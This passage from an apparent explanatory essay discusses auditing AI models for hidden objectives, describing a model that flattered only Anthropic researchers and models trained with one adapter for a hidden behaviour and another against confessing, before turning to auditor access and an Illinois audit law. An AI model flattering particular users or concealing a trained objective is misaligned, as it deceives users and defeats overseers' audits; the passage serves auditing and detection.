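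Some behaviours appear only with certain users. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely exposed this. When the auditor had the model write the user's messages, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could look for similar clues about which users to imitate in logs from the sessions that trained the planner.

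The way Sheshadri and colleagues built these models also suggests a recombination test. They trained one adapter to produce the hidden behaviour, froze it, trained a second adapter against confessing, and then added the two together. With only the first adapter, the models often confessed when asked, so an auditor with both adapters could switch off the second and ask. An auditor with only the combined weights can't do this, so companies should store adapters separately if they want anyone to be able to check them.

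### Access and the law

Outside auditors rarely control what they can publish. One example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of AI research, not hidden objectives. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to internal evidence and could freely share its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers couldn't check how well the evidence supported those conclusions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Evaluators with that much access could compare a training record with the training code and logs.

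From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first US state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its published safety framework and met its reporting duties. The framework and duties cover frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A retriever or scoring tool would almost never qualify on its own. If the hotel assistant's writer were a frontier model, the audit would examine the developer that made it, and nobody would have to audit the travel company's retriever or its choice of scoring tool.
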